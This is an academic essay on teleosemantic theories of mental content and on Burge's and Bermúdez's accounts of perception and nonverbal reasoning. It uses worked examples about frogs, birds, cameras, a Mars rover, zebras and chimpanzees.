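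### What the frog can tell apart

Karen Neander thought that the content of a perceptual state depends on the function of the system that produces it. Lettvin and colleagues reported in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, and will leap at any small object that moves like an insect. On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual state means that there is frog food, because snapping fed earlier frogs only when food was there. Neander replied that selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity to nutritional value, because frogs' eyes and brains have never responded to it as such. They respond only to things that are small, dark and moving, so she concluded that the state represents something small, dark and moving. On her account, a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet makes no perceptual error, but a frog with a damaged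 thalamus does when it snaps at the experimenter's hand or its own leg.

Neander's theory must also explain why the state represents a moving thing and not the light that comes from it, since the visual system responds to both. She answered that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the thing, and not the reverse. This resembles Fodor's asymmetric dependence, but here the asymmetry comes from the history of the species.

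Physiological work on toads supports Neander's choice of content. Certain cells in a toad's midbrain respond to narrow objects that move lengthwise, as worms do, and directly make the toad turn towards them. Egan holds in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that Neander's analysis of this research should end the dispute among teleosemanticists about what the toad's state represents.

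Paul Pietroski makes the same point against Millikan with his story of the kimu, who are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, and climb a hill each morning to see something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way, even though a kimu would run happily to a red flag in a crowd of snorf and might not recognise a snorf in front of it. Millikan accepted this consequence. On Neander's theory, the kimu represent red, which explains much better why they would run to the flag.

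But an approach that relies on causes is hard to extend to thought, because we can think about things that have not caused our thoughts, such as tomorrow. Neander intended her 2017 theory only for perceptual states, and according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it leaves out the content of beliefs and desires.

### The bird that flees from pigeons

Several species of bird flee when a winged shape passes overhead. Hawks were their main predators, so on a biological account the system that triggers this response has the function of detecting hawks. But most of the shapes may be harmless, and it can seem odd that selection would produce a detector that is nearly always wrong.

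A calculation with invented figures shows why it would. Suppose that 1 in 100 winged shapes is a hawk, that each flight costs the bird 1 unit of energy, and that being caught is as bad as losing 1,000 units. For every 100 shapes, the average costs are:

- never fleeing: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000
- always fleeing: 100 × 1 = 100
- fleeing from only 10 of the shapes, but missing one hawk in five: 10 × 1 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 210

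The bird that always flees raises 99 false alarms for every real hawk and still does best. The more discriminating bird is right far more often, but its rare mistakes cost more than all the flights it saves. In general, fleeing pays whenever

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the shape is a hawk, *L* is the loss if a hawk catches the bird, and *c* is the cost of a flight.

Teleosemanticists can therefore say that the state means "hawk" because of the few occasions when fleeing saved a bird's life, and that it misrepresents the rest of the time. Burge objects that the bird's visual system cannot distinguish a hawk from anything else of that shape, and concludes that accuracy in perception does not consist in biological success.

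Aguilera Dreyse thinks Burge overlooked a reply that Neander had made available in 1995. The bird may detect hawks by detecting winged shapes. Both descriptions of its function are then true, since the visual mechanism has the function of detecting winged shapes and the larger system for escaping predators has the function of detecting hawks.

That reconciles the two functions, but it doesn't settle whether the bird misrepresents anything when it flees from a pigeon, performing one function and failing at the other. To see the shape correctly but wrongly take it for a hawk, the bird would need a second state that means "hawk" and can vary independently of the state that represents the shape, perhaps because the bird has learned that some winged shapes are safe. If the shape simply triggers the bird's escape, there is no such state, and Neander's later theory gives the more plausible answer,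 that the bird accurately represents a winged shape. Its evolutionary history then explains why fleeing from one is useful.

### Content without a mind

If the bacterium's state has content, so do states of many organisms that hardly anyone credits with thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has representations. Some defenders accept this but say that a bacterium's content is rudimentary and quite unlike that of a belief. They then need further conditions for a state to count as a belief, while others have added conditions for it to count as a representation at all.

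Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, asks what is required for representations simpler than beliefs and desires. He requires, among other things, that a system produce its outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this condition, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely meets it. Peter Schulte proposes a stricter condition, that sensory states represent only if the system that produces them has perceptual constancy, so that it can register the same size or colour while the stimulation varies. Patrick Butlin thinks perceptual constancy is unnecessary if the consumer is "active", meaning that one process generates behaviour and a separate process fits it to the surroundings.

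Papineau explains the content of beliefs by how they work with desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his theory, the content of a desire is the effect it has the function of producing, and the content of a belief is the condition which guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it works with. If Peter wants food and a belief leads him to go to the fridge, the content of that belief is that there is food in the fridge. Real actions depend on many beliefs, so Papineau has to compare whole sets of them to isolate what each one contributes. In his earlier work he doubted that creatures without beliefs and desires had states with definite contents, but by 2016 he had extended the theory to them.

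Millikan listed six differences between the bacterium and humans, who have language. People can represent things other than the time and place of the representation itself. They can store representations for later use. They can also have representations that command without describing anything, whereas the bacterium's state both indicates a direction and prompts movement. Finally, people draw inferences, keep track of whether they are dealing with the same thing again, and use negation.

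Evolved functions may seem unable to supply the content of thoughts that did not help our ancestors reproduce, such as thoughts about quarks or a desire to bury a broken phone under a magnolia. Papineau can answer that new desires combine concepts that got their contents in simpler desires. Millikan can appeal to derived functions. If a mechanism evolved to learn faces, then what it produces when you meet a new neighbour has the function of recognising that neighbour, even though she played no part in the mechanism's evolution. Neither reply yet explains in detail how anyone comes to think about quarks, but rival theories of content don't explain it either.

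None of these further conditions follows from the idea that content depends on function. Someone who thought content had another source could adopt Papineau's condition, or Millikan's six, unchanged. So even if teleosemantics is right about what the bacterium's state represents, the conditions its defenders add have to determine which systems have minds.

### Functions from engineers

Engineers designed the vending machine to release drinks in exchange for payment. If designed functions can determine content, and we interpret the stored total by its consumer (the part of the machine that releases the drink), a total of 100 means that the customer has paid a pound. The machine then misrepresents the payment when it accepts a coin that has been withdrawn from circulation. If we interpret the total by its producer (the part that registers the coins), it means only that certain discs have gone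 in, and accepting the withdrawn coin causes no error.

Haugeland's objection that a computer's meaning is borrowed applies in either case. Put in terms of functions, it runs as follows:

1. The machine's state has its content because of its function.
2. It has that function because its designers intended it to.
3. The designers' intentions already had content.
4. So the content of the machine's state is derived from the designers' minds.

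Dretske's recipe principle implies that a theory of where content first comes from cannot rely on designers' intentions. As Shea explains, if every thought got its meaning from further thoughts, the explanation would never end. But it doesn't follow that a state with a designer in its history has no content of its own.

Millikan applies the same definition of proper function to organs, learned behaviour, words and artefacts, and holds that intentions have proper functions too. The machine's function then derives from natural selection through its designers' intentions, and the function of a frog's eye also derives from natural selection. A derived function cannot by itself make content borrowed, because the mechanism that learns faces gives your thought of your neighbour a derived function and the thought is still yours.

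A critic can reply that an engineer has intentions and the face-learning mechanism has none, but dog breeding suggests that someone's purposes can shape a system's functions without making its content derived. If a shepherd breeds only from dogs that notice straying sheep, later dogs notice strays partly because he wanted them to, yet we don't conclude that their perceptions merely have the content he intended. The comparison is imperfect, because dogs' eyes evolved long before there were shepherds. Manufacturers also keep copying machines that work and stop making those that jam, which comes close to the first of Millikan's two conditions.

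Even if the machine has content of its own, that is not enough to give it a mind. It probably passes Shea's test, since many different payments release the drink, but it has no beliefs by Papineau's or Fodor's standards.

### A duplicate with no past

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and the molecules there forming, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, greets his friends and answers questions as he would, but it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On the usual versions of teleosemantics, its eyes have no function, its brain states have no content, and it has no beliefs.

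Millikan had already described such a double in 1984 and accepted this result. She compared its heart to fool's gold, which looks enough like gold to deceive competent people. She meant her definition of function to work like the definition of water as H₂O, which identifies what underlies the familiar signs and need not fit every case we can imagine. In the actual world, nothing so well organised has ever arisen without selection, so good organisation is a reliable sign of function, though it is not what gives a thing its function.

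This reply shows that our first reaction to Swampman could be mistaken, but not that history underlies representation as molecular structure underlies the familiar properties of water. Papineau concedes that Swampman might have thoughts, but says that teleosemantics is a claim only about what thoughts are in the actual world. Schulte objects that a theory meant to reduce representation to selected functions cannot allow even the possibility of representation without them.

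Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp*, agrees with Millikan that we can't simply assume that Swampman represents anything, but uses the thought experiment differently. Neuroscientists find out whether a brain area contributes to a task by studying subjects in whom it is damaged. In the same way, we can imagine the subject of a cognitive science explanation without its evolutionary history and see whether the explanation still works. If it works just as well, the history was not contributing to it. Egan reaches a similar conclusion about the real toad. To explain how it recognises prey, scientists describe what its cells respond to and how later processing uses their signals, and these are facts about the toad as it is now.

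The standard of correctness is harder to replace. In Egan's example, a system that adds computes correctly if its states for 57 and 43 lead to the state for 100, and makes a mistake if they lead to the state for 99, whatever its origins. But this assumes that the system is an adder. It could instead be correctly computing a slightly different function, on which 57 and 43 give 99. Given its other answers, addition may be by far the simplest description, which is a reason to prefer it that doesn't depend on the past. For an evolved organ, history provides another reason to prefer one description. Piccinini instead bases functions on what a part contributes to the organism's survival and other goals, so Swampman's eyes may acquire a function with little or no history.

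Shea also bases functions on history, but he accepts more kinds of history. Functions can come from natural selection, learning with feedback, a behaviour's past contribution to the individual's own survival, or design. Swampman has no functions when it is created, but it begins to acquire them, and with them content, once its behaviour has kept it alive or it has learned from feedback. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that on this view a language model's lack of evolutionary history need not prevent it from representing, since training can also supply functions.

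The wider range of histories removes much of the implausibility, but not all of it. When Swampman first steps back from the edge of the water, the state that guides it has no content, yet some time later a state of the same type does. Shea can reply that there is no record of success for content to explain until then. But he also accepts designed functions, so a rover could represent the ground ahead on its first day on Mars, while Swampman would represent nothing on its first day, even if it seemed to describe the rover in detail.

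## Burge: perception as the first form of mind

On Shea's theory, a state can get its content from several kinds of history. Tyler Burge, best known for arguing that the content of a person's thoughts depends partly on her language community (1979), agrees that the past helps determine what perceptions are about. But he thinks that whether a creature perceives at all depends on what its senses can do now. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argued that mental representation begins with perception, well before belief or language. *Perception: First Form of Mind* (2022) added a detailed account of the structure of perceptual content and its image-like format.

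In *Perception: Where Mind Begins*, Burge (2014) names two marks of mind, consciousness and representation, and concentrates on representation. He thinks perception doesn't require consciousness. People with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their field of view but still respond to things there, and Burge holds that they perceive those things.

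For Burge, a representational state can be accurate or inaccurate, and this is part of what makes it the kind of state it is. Describing a planet's position as a more or less accurate representation of its usual orbit would explain nothing in astronomy. Burge uses the term "information registration" for states that merely correlate with something, even if correlating with it is their biological function. Burge (2014) points out in *Reply to Block* that the first stages of vision are of this kind.

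### Two cards that send the same light

The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how much light falls on it and on its reflectance, the fraction of that light it sends back:

light reaching the eye = illumination × reflectance

A pale card with a reflectance of 0.8, under a dim lamp supplying 50 units of light, reflects 40 units to the eye (50 × 0.8). A grey card with a reflectance of 0.4, under a lamp twice as bright, also reflects 40 units (100 × 0.4). A light meter aimed at each card would give the same reading, yet people can usually see which card is pale.

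Neighbouring surfaces help. Suppose a sheet of white paper with a reflectance of 0.9 lies beside each card. It sends 45 units in the dim light and 90 in the bright light. Since the same light falls on the card and the paper, the illumination cancels out when we divide one by the other:

40/45 = 0.8/0.9 and 40/90 = 0.4/0.9

If the visual system takes the brightest surface in view to be white, with a reflectance of 0.9, it can compute that the first card's reflectance is 0.8 and the second's is 0.4.

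This doesn't always work. If the grey card lies beside a slightly lighter grey one, with a reflectance of 0.45, the two send 40 and 45 in the bright light. The pale card and the white paper send the same amounts in the dim light, so the two numbers can't distinguish the scenes. A visual system that takes the brightest surface for white will be right about the dim scene and wrong about the bright one. Real vision uses many more clues, but it faces the same difficulty.

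Sensory stimulation is always compatible with many different causes. Burge calls this the underdetermination problem and treats it as the central problem of perceptual psychology in a lecture that Barcellos (2026) translated into Portuguese (*Tradução do original “Origins of Perception”*). Perceptual systems form their states in regular ways that favour some of these causes over others. Illusions occur when an unusual cause produces the stimulation that a more usual one would.

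Lightness constancy is the capacity to see a surface as equally light or dark under different illumination. It is one of many perceptual constancies, which Burge defines as capacities to represent a thing or a property as the same despite significant variation in sensory stimulation. Shape constancy lets us see a square as square from the front or at an angle. Bats have location constancy, because their sonar can place quite different objects at the same distance and direction.

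Burge thinks that a sensory system is perceptual if and only if it has constancies. He doesn't offer this as a definition, which would be circular because a perceptual constancy is already a capacity to perceive. For the same reason, it is trivial that a system with constancies is perceptual. The claim that every perceptual system has constancies is mainly a conjecture about actual animals. According to this conjecture, if a sense has no constancies, scientists can explain how it works without describing its states as accurate or inaccurate.

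Perceptual constancies matter to Burge because they separate features of the surroundings from features of the momentary stimulation alone. He calls this separation objectification. The resulting perception has a simple structure, roughly "this *F*", which picks out a particular thing and attributes a property to it. A perception can therefore fail because nothing is there to pick out, or because the thing lacks that property.

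### Sensing without perceiving

Many animals find their way by methods that, according to Burge, involve no perception. A moth can fly towards a light by comparing the stimulation on the two sides of its body and turning towards the side where it is stronger. Salmon return to their spawning grounds, sometimes across thousands of miles of ocean, by following a series of chemical traces. These methods depend on how strong the stimulation is and where on the body it occurs.

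Path integration is more complicated. If an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, the straight line home is

√(30² + 40²) = 50 metres

and many ants walk back along something close to that line. To do so, an ant needs some mechanism that accumulates its movements and turns. In some animals this mechanism uses the energy spent on each step and the strain on the joints in turning. Burge says that it need not represent space at all, because registering steps and strains is enough to explain the walk home. If the mechanism receives its input from perception, however, he accepts that the whole system represents space.

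Accuracy may not be so easy to leave out. If someone picks up the ant just before it heads home and puts it down ten metres away, it will walk its 50 metres and end up ten metres from the nest. We would naturally say that the ant was wrong about where the nest was. Burge can reply that we can explain where it ended up from its steps, its turns and the move, without saying that it made an error. His distinction between sensing and perceiving therefore depends on a judgement about which explanations are good enough.

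On Burge's view, evidence that the honeybee has a mind would come from its vision rather than its navigation. To test an animal for colour constancy, we can train it to expect food on a card of one colour, then change the lamp so that a different card sends its eyes the light that the first card used to send. An animal with colour constancy should still go to the first card, whereas one that only registers light will go to the other. Burge reports that bees and birds tend to have colour constancy, but many mammals seem to lack it. He also credits spiders with constancies, and holds that many birds and mammals can keep track of an object as the same object. Since the simplest animals known to have constancies are certain arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, he concludes that representational mind begins there.

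One of Burge's examples poses a problem for his account. He cites a 2006 study by Adrian Dyer as evidence that some colour constancy in bumblebees arises in the retina, with almost no processing. The simplest such mechanism would divide each receptor's response by its recent average. If a flower sends 40 units of blue light when the average is 50, and 80 when the average is 100, the result is 0.8 both times. Digital cameras correct colours in much the same way. But Burge also says that general weighting and averaging techniques are typical of sensing without perception. If an adjustment this simple counts as a constancy, he needs another way to distinguish perception from sensing, and if it doesn't, this evidence doesn't show that bumblebees perceive.

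### Getting something right

Burge rejects the teleosemantic view that accuracy depends on biological function. Biological functions contribute to survival and reproduction, whereas accuracy is a relation between a state and what it represents. He adds that a bird that flees from every winged shape might even benefit from its false alarms, because the extra flights would make it stronger and more agile. In conversation with Carlos Muñoz-Suárez, he said that the job of perceptual states is "to get something right, not to get something done" (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez (2014), in *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation*).

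Burge therefore holds that perceptual systems have a separate representational function, which is to represent accurately. A system that misrepresents its surroundings fails in this function even if the animal benefits. Accuracy is also not the same as statistical normality, because an animal can accurately perceive something that has never appeared before.

Graham (2014), in *The Function of Perception*, reconstructs the argument against biological function in roughly these steps:

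1. A capacity is a biological function of some trait only if the capacity contributes to survival and reproduction in itself.
2. Accuracy contributes nothing in itself, since only the behaviour it leads to does any good.
3. So accuracy is not a biological function of perception.

Graham accepts the second step but not the first. Surviving and reproducing would meet the first step's condition, but they are what functions are supposed to explain. The heart would fail it, because moving blood around the body helps an animal only if the blood carries something its tissues need. Graham argues that accurate vision helps people survive in the same indirect way, by informing them about distant food and predators.

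In *Burge on representation and biological function*, Vicente agrees with Burge that accuracy and biological benefit don't always go together, but thinks both can still be matters of biological function. Borrowing an idea from Dretske, he considers an animal with a state that correlates with sudden changes nearby and comes to make the animal flee. If natural selection preserves this link between the state and fleeing, the state acquires the functions of indicating sudden changes and causing flight. It can then perform either function while failing at the other. Similarly, a temperature sensor acquires the function of indicating the temperature when someone builds it into a thermostat to control the heating.

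These replies are convincing, but they barely weaken Burge's criterion. Perception could begin with constancies even if its accuracy were a biological function, and Graham says that he and Burge are not at cross-purposes. Vicente likewise accepts that registering stimulation differs greatly from working out its distant causes. He only asks why this shouldn't be a difference between two kinds of biological function.

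### Agents that do not perceive

Burge also needs a reason to say that an animal perceives, and not just some part of its brain, and he appeals to agency. He counts behaviour as agency when the whole organism produces it in a coordinated way, through its central capacities and not just one of its subsystems. Eating, mating and navigating are examples, but reflexes are not.

Agency in this sense is older than perception. Burge regards paramecia and amoebas as agents because they swim and eat, although they only register stimulation. A more advanced form of agency, which he calls psychological, appeared when perceptions began to guide such activities. The perceptions belong to the individual because they guide what it does.

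Fulda also separates agency from cognition. He argues that single-celled organisms are too adaptable to be mere machines but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that cognition requires. This supports Burge's claim that agency can exist without perception, but it doesn't explain what makes a capacity "central" in a cell that has no nervous system. If coordination among the cell's parts is enough, many machines would also have central capacities.

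*Visual Perception and the Origin of Objectivity* accepts that objective representation has a lower border but places it in how perceivers represent their own bodies, not in vision. The disagreement with Burge may be smaller than it appears, because he counts the ability to locate a sensation on the body as a perceptual constancy, though not the mere registration of strain in a joint.

### Birds that flee from boomerangs

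Burge says an organism's biological activities provide a framework for what its perceptions can represent. He also derives the representational function of a perceptual system from the best current explanations in psychology. Aguilera Dreyse objects that combining a species' past with a system's present role does not settle what the system represents.

His example is a species of bird whose ancestors evolved to flee from hawks. People nearby start throwing boomerangs, and falling boomerangs kill many of the birds. Some escape because a boomerang's shape sets off the old response. The hawks in the area then die out, leaving boomerangs as the only danger the response protects against. The history of the species suggests that the birds' state represents hawks, and its present role suggests boomerangs. Based only on how their visual system works, the state seems to represent anything with a winged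 silhouette.

In his interview, Burge says that biology constrains content only in a very general way. It rules out categories that have played little part in animals' lives, such as patterns of stimulation or the contrived objects that philosophers invent, but it doesn't select one specific content. The specific content depends on what the perceiver can tell apart and on which constancies it has. This implies that if the birds can't tell hawks from boomerangs, they perceive either one only as a winged shape, both before and after the hawks disappear.

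This answer assumes that the birds have a relevant constancy. A hawk with a wingspan of 1 metre, seen from 50 metres away, takes up the same angle at the eye as a 40-centimetre boomerang 20 metres away:

1/50 = 0.4/20 = 0.02 radians

If the bird flees from anything dark with wings that takes up this angle, it may be registering a pattern on its retina without perceiving a distant object. In that case, its state has no content by Burge's standard. If the bird can tell the small, near object from the large, distant one, it perceives their sizes, and so can distinguish the boomerang from the hawk even if it flees from both.

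Burge sometimes makes the problem harder for himself. Vicente notes that Burge allows perceptions to represent things as prey or as danger, and treats facts from zoology as partly determining their content, but that he describes no perceptual process that would produce "danger". If the bird's state can mean "danger", we have to ask again whether it means danger from a predator or from anything that falls out of the sky. Burge would do better to keep to properties such as shape, size and distance, for which perceptual psychologists have described the processes.

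### A camera that finds faces

Aguilera Dreyse's other objection is that machines also have constancies. Burge explains what makes a computing system's states representational by appealing to its representational function, which Aguilera Dreyse thinks only replaces one puzzle with another. The appeal to constancies is more informative, but Aguilera Dreyse thinks a vending machine has one, because it responds in the same way to many combinations of coins worth a pound. He argues that a digital camera that finds faces is even closer to human vision.

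He doesn't describe how such a camera works. One influential method, which Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001, finds upright faces seen from the front:

1. The software places a small square window, 24 pixels on each side, over a grey version of the picture.
2. It rescales the brightness values inside the window so that their spread is always the same.
3. It adds up the brightness in one rectangle and subtracts the sum for a neighbouring one. For example, it checks whether the band where the eyes would be is darker than the band across the upper cheeks.
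4. It combines many such comparisons, using weights and thresholds learned from thousands of labelled pictures. Most windows fail after a few comparisons, and the rest go on to further stages.
5. It repeats the process across the picture, with windows of different sizes, and marks a face wherever a window passes every stage.

The second step looks like lightness constancy. Suppose that the eye band has a reflectance of 0.3 and the cheeks 0.5, and that the two bands are the same size. Under 100 units of light they send 30 and 50. The difference is 20, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is 10. Under 200 units they send 60 and 100, so the difference is 40 and the standard deviation is 20. The rescaled difference is the same:

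20/10 = 40/20 = 2

The brightness of the lamp therefore does not affect the result. But a face with half the reflectance, 0.15 around the eyes and 0.25 on the cheeks, also gives 2. The software cancels the effect of the lamp by discarding the overall brightness, which also removes the information about how light or dark the face is. A visual system with lightness constancy would recover that information.

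The same is true of size. A face 20 centimetres tall and 2 metres away fills the same window as a doll's face 10 centimetres tall and 1 metre away. The output is a square drawn on the picture, with no indication of how big the face is or how far away.

Burge distinguishes having a constancy from merely tolerating variation, since every sensory system ignores some differences in stimulation. He adds that perceptual processing is organised around particular properties of the surroundings. The camera meets that standard fairly well, because its comparisons are specific to faces. But its method doesn't separate the face's own properties from the effects of lighting and distance on the image, so Burge can reasonably deny that this camera has the constancies he requires. The vending machine is easier to rule out, because it recognises a pound in many combinations by using arithmetic, not different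 views of the same thing.

### A rover that measures distance

The Mars rovers are a better counterexample than the camera. They carried pairs of cameras a short distance apart, and a computer can work out how far away a stone is from the difference between its positions in the two pictures. If *f* is the focal length measured in pixels, *b* the distance between the cameras and *d* the difference in position, then

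distance = *f* × *b* / *d*

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.2 metres apart, a difference of 40 pixels puts the stone at 5 metres, and a difference of 20 pixels puts it at 10 metres. Multiplying the distance by the width of the stone's image and dividing by the focal length gives its real width. If the image is 50 pixels wide at 5 metres and 25 pixels wide at 10 metres, the results are

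5 × 50/1,000 = 10 × 25/1,000 = 0.25 metres

The image has shrunk by half, but the computed size is the same, which is what size constancy requires. The system can also go wrong in the way Burge describes. If the software matches a point in one picture with the wrong point in the other, it will compute a false distance, and the rover may steer around an obstacle that isn't there. Burge counts perceiving distance from the angle at which two eyes converge as one of the visual constancies.

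The first of Burge's two replies appeals to how scientists explain perception. He holds that science is justified in positing representations when they help to explain things successfully, and perceptual psychologists explain how people come to see things accurately and when they fall into illusions. Engineers can explain everything the rover does from its pixel values and its program, without mentioning accuracy. Burge argues that perceptual psychology has no equivalent of the program. Scientists describe neurons, and they describe states that represent the world, but they have found no level in between at which the brain handles symbols that we can identify without knowing what they represent.

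That is a real difference between the two kinds of explanation, but it doesn't clearly exclude the rover. An engineer who wants to know why it swerved will look for a wrong distance estimate, much as a psychologist looks for the source of an illusion. The program also explains the swerve, but that doesn't make the wrong estimate irrelevant, just as explaining a bee's behavior in terms of neurons doesn't make its perceptions irrelevant. *Perception, Representation, Realism, and Function* (2022) argues more generally that Burge's appeal to explanatory practice doesn't establish that perceptual states have accuracy conditions by nature, although it may support a different view of perception as representation.

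His other reply appeals to agency. A camera that finds a face only adjusts its focus, which is hardly an action of a whole organism. But a rover finds its own way, and Aguilera Dreyse points out that agency in Burge's sense is so elementary that rovers seem to have it. Burge could insist that the relevant activities must serve biological needs, as eating and mating do. That would exclude the rover because it isn't alive, but he would then have to explain why life should matter, since the rover's distance measurements guide its movement as a bee's perception guides its flight.

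Burge could instead accept that such a rover perceives. Since he separates perception from belief and consciousness, he would only have to hold that some of the rover's states can be right or wrong about a stone's size and distance. The rover might still have no thoughts about the stone and no reason for going around it.

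## Bermúdez: acting for reasons without words

José Luis Bermúdez thinks that human infants who cannot yet speak and many animals act for reasons. In *Thinking Without Words* (2003), he set out to show how scientists can explain what these creatures do by what they believe and want. To do that, he had to say when such an explanation is called for, and his answer in effect separates creatures that think from those that don't.

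### When behaviour needs a psychological explanation

Aguilera Dreyse reports three conditions that Bermúdez placed on psychological explanations:

1. They explain behaviour that no law connects directly with what reaches the creature's senses.
2. They appeal to several psychological states that work together.
3. The states they appeal to can misrepresent.

The first two conditions exclude fixed action patterns, which are inborn movements that a particular sight or sound sets off. A greylag goose that sees an egg just outside its nest stretches out its neck and rolls the egg back with its bill. If someone takes the egg away halfway through, the goose usually finishes the movement. The sight of the egg is enough to predict the movement, and no belief has to combine with a desire to produce it.

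Most conditioned behavior fails Bermúdez's test in the same way, because once Pavlov had trained his dogs, one could predict their salivation from the bell. Bermúdez is stricter here than Dretske, who credited a bird with a simple belief because it had learned to fly away at the sight of a Monarch butterfly.

Gibson's theory of direct perception is harder to exclude. Gibson held that animals perceive opportunities for action in their surroundings, which he called "affordances". On this view, a rabbit running from a fox sees a gap in the hedge as a way through, without inferring anything. Such an explanation may meet the second condition, because it combines what the rabbit perceives with what it needs. Bermúdez ruled it out by the first condition, that an action needs a psychological explanation only if we could not have predicted it from the surroundings and the sensory input alone.

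Taken literally, this doesn't exclude Gibson. A hungry rabbit and a well-fed one may look at the same clover and behave differently, so the scene alone does not predict what either will do. Bermúdez objected that a Gibsonian animal can act only on what it perceives at the time. His first condition is best read as requiring the behaviour to depend on something the creature is not perceiving.

Bermúdez thought that animals cannot make proper inferences, which are the obvious way to get from the present scene to what is out of sight. He argued that proper inference involves thinking about thoughts, and that this requires a public language (the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* summarises the argument). He therefore needed an account of belief and reasoning that does not depend on proper inference.

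### What a thirsty zebra believes

Bermúdez's account of belief is a version of success semantics, which defines the contents of beliefs and desires by what would make actions succeed. Butterfill (2004), in *Review of Thinking without Words by Jose Luis Bermudez*, quotes the definition of a belief's content as the condition that would have to hold for its associated desires to be satisfied. The content of a desire is the state of affairs that would, "in the right way", end the behaviour the desire causes.

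Suppose that a zebra walks over a hill to a watering hole whenever it is thirsty. We work out its desire first and its belief second:

1. The zebra stops searching once it has drunk, so its desire is for water.
2. Some state inside the zebra, together with this desire, sends it over the hill.
3. Going over the hill will satisfy the desire only if there is water on the other side.
4. So the content of that state is that there is water on the other side of the hill.

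This belief meets the conditions because it concerns something out of view, produces behaviour only when combined with a desire, and is false if the hole has dried up. The theory resembles Papineau's, but it relies on what satisfies the desire rather than on what the desire evolved to bring about.

Bermúdez needs the words "in the right way" because a search can end without satisfying the desire behind it. If a lion appears on the hill, the zebra will stop walking towards the water, but it did not want to see a lion. Bermúdez has to exclude such cases without defining the right way as the one that satisfies the desire, because satisfaction is what he is trying to define.

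A second refinement concerns how the zebra thinks of the place. It might identify the watering hole by its distance and direction, or by the dead tree beside it. Both beliefs lead to successful action under the same condition, that there is water there, but they are different beliefs because only the second would lead the zebra astray if someone moved the tree. The book's chapter *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures Modes of Presentation* (2003) therefore adds how the creature apprehends a state of affairs to the account of what it believes.

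Bermúdez did not think success semantics works for human beliefs. Butterfill describes Bermúdez's strategy as recycling, which means taking a theory that is too crude for human thought and asking whether it fits a creature whose thinking is more limited. Bermúdez treated negation the same way.

### Reasoning at the watering hole

Now suppose that the zebra has reached the top of the hill. It can see a gazelle drinking, but the reeds could hide a lion. In this neighbourhood, gazelles and lions are never at the water together. A person could reason as follows, with *G* for "the gazelle is at the watering hole" and *L* for "the lion is at the watering hole":

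1. Either the gazelle is not there or the lion is not there (not-*G* or not-*L*).
2. The gazelle is there (*G*).
3. So the lion is not there (not-*L*).

The first line is equivalent to "if *G*, then not-*L*". Logicians apply "not", "or" and "if" to whole sentences, and Bermúdez thought animals cannot do this with their thoughts. He proposed a simpler substitute for each piece of logic the argument needs.

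In place of "not", the zebra has pairs of contrary predicates, such as "present" and "absent". It doesn't deny the thought that the lion is present. It has a different thought, equally simple, that the lion is absent. Bermúdez called this protonegation. In place of "if", the zebra is sensitive to a causal regularity, which he called protocausation. He thought this ability must be widespread among animals, because it is so useful for survival. The zebra then gets to the water in four steps:

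1. From experience, it has come to track a regularity that connects the gazelle's presence with the lion's absence.
2. It sees that the gazelle is present.
3. Because it tracks the regularity, it comes to believe that the lion is absent.
4. This belief combines with its thirst, and it goes down to drink.

The zebra never thinks "either the gazelle is absent or the lion is". Contrary predicates could not express that thought, because it is about how two facts are related, not where any one animal is. The regularity appears only in how the zebra moves from one belief to the next. The zebra also does not recognise that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Bermúdez (2006), in *Animal reasoning and proto-logic*, describes this as reasoning that uses neither logical concepts nor the internal structure of thoughts.

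Contraries are also weaker than negation, because most pairs allow something in between, although "present" and "absent" do not. Water that is not hot may be lukewarm, so an animal that inferred "cold" from "not hot" would often be wrong.

The causal half of the account raises a more serious problem. Lions keep gazelles away, so the causal regularity runs from the lion's presence to the gazelle's absence. To use it, the zebra has to reason backwards: the gazelle isn't absent, so the lion isn't present. Bermúdez allowed animals a primitive version of this step, but an animal that can predict effects from causes may not be able to take it.

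Perhaps the zebra has only learned that drinking is safe when gazelles are about. Then it needs no backward step, but conditioning would explain its behavior, and by Bermúdez's own conditions it would not be reasoning. A keeper could in principle test which explanation is right by tethering a gazelle beside the water. The gazelle can't run away, so its presence no longer shows that there is no lion. A zebra that understood the cause would hesitate if it had a chance to see what the rope does, while one that relied on the association would drink.

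### Two cups and three

Experiments on great apes closely resemble the watering-hole example. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, describes a task in which an experimenter hides food in one of two cups behind a screen, removes the screen and shows the ape that one cup is empty. In a recent version, 14 of 16 chimpanzees chose the other cup well above chance, and the group chose correctly in 95% of trials.

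Bermúdez can say that the chimpanzee gets from "absent here" to "present there" without having the concepts "or" and "not". The philosopher Michael Rescorla has suggested instead that animals update something like a map, on which one location becomes more probable as another becomes less so. The psychologist Susan Carey and her colleagues have proposed a still simpler explanation, that the ape guesses the food is in one cup and tries the other if that cup is empty, without understanding that the food had to be in one or the other.

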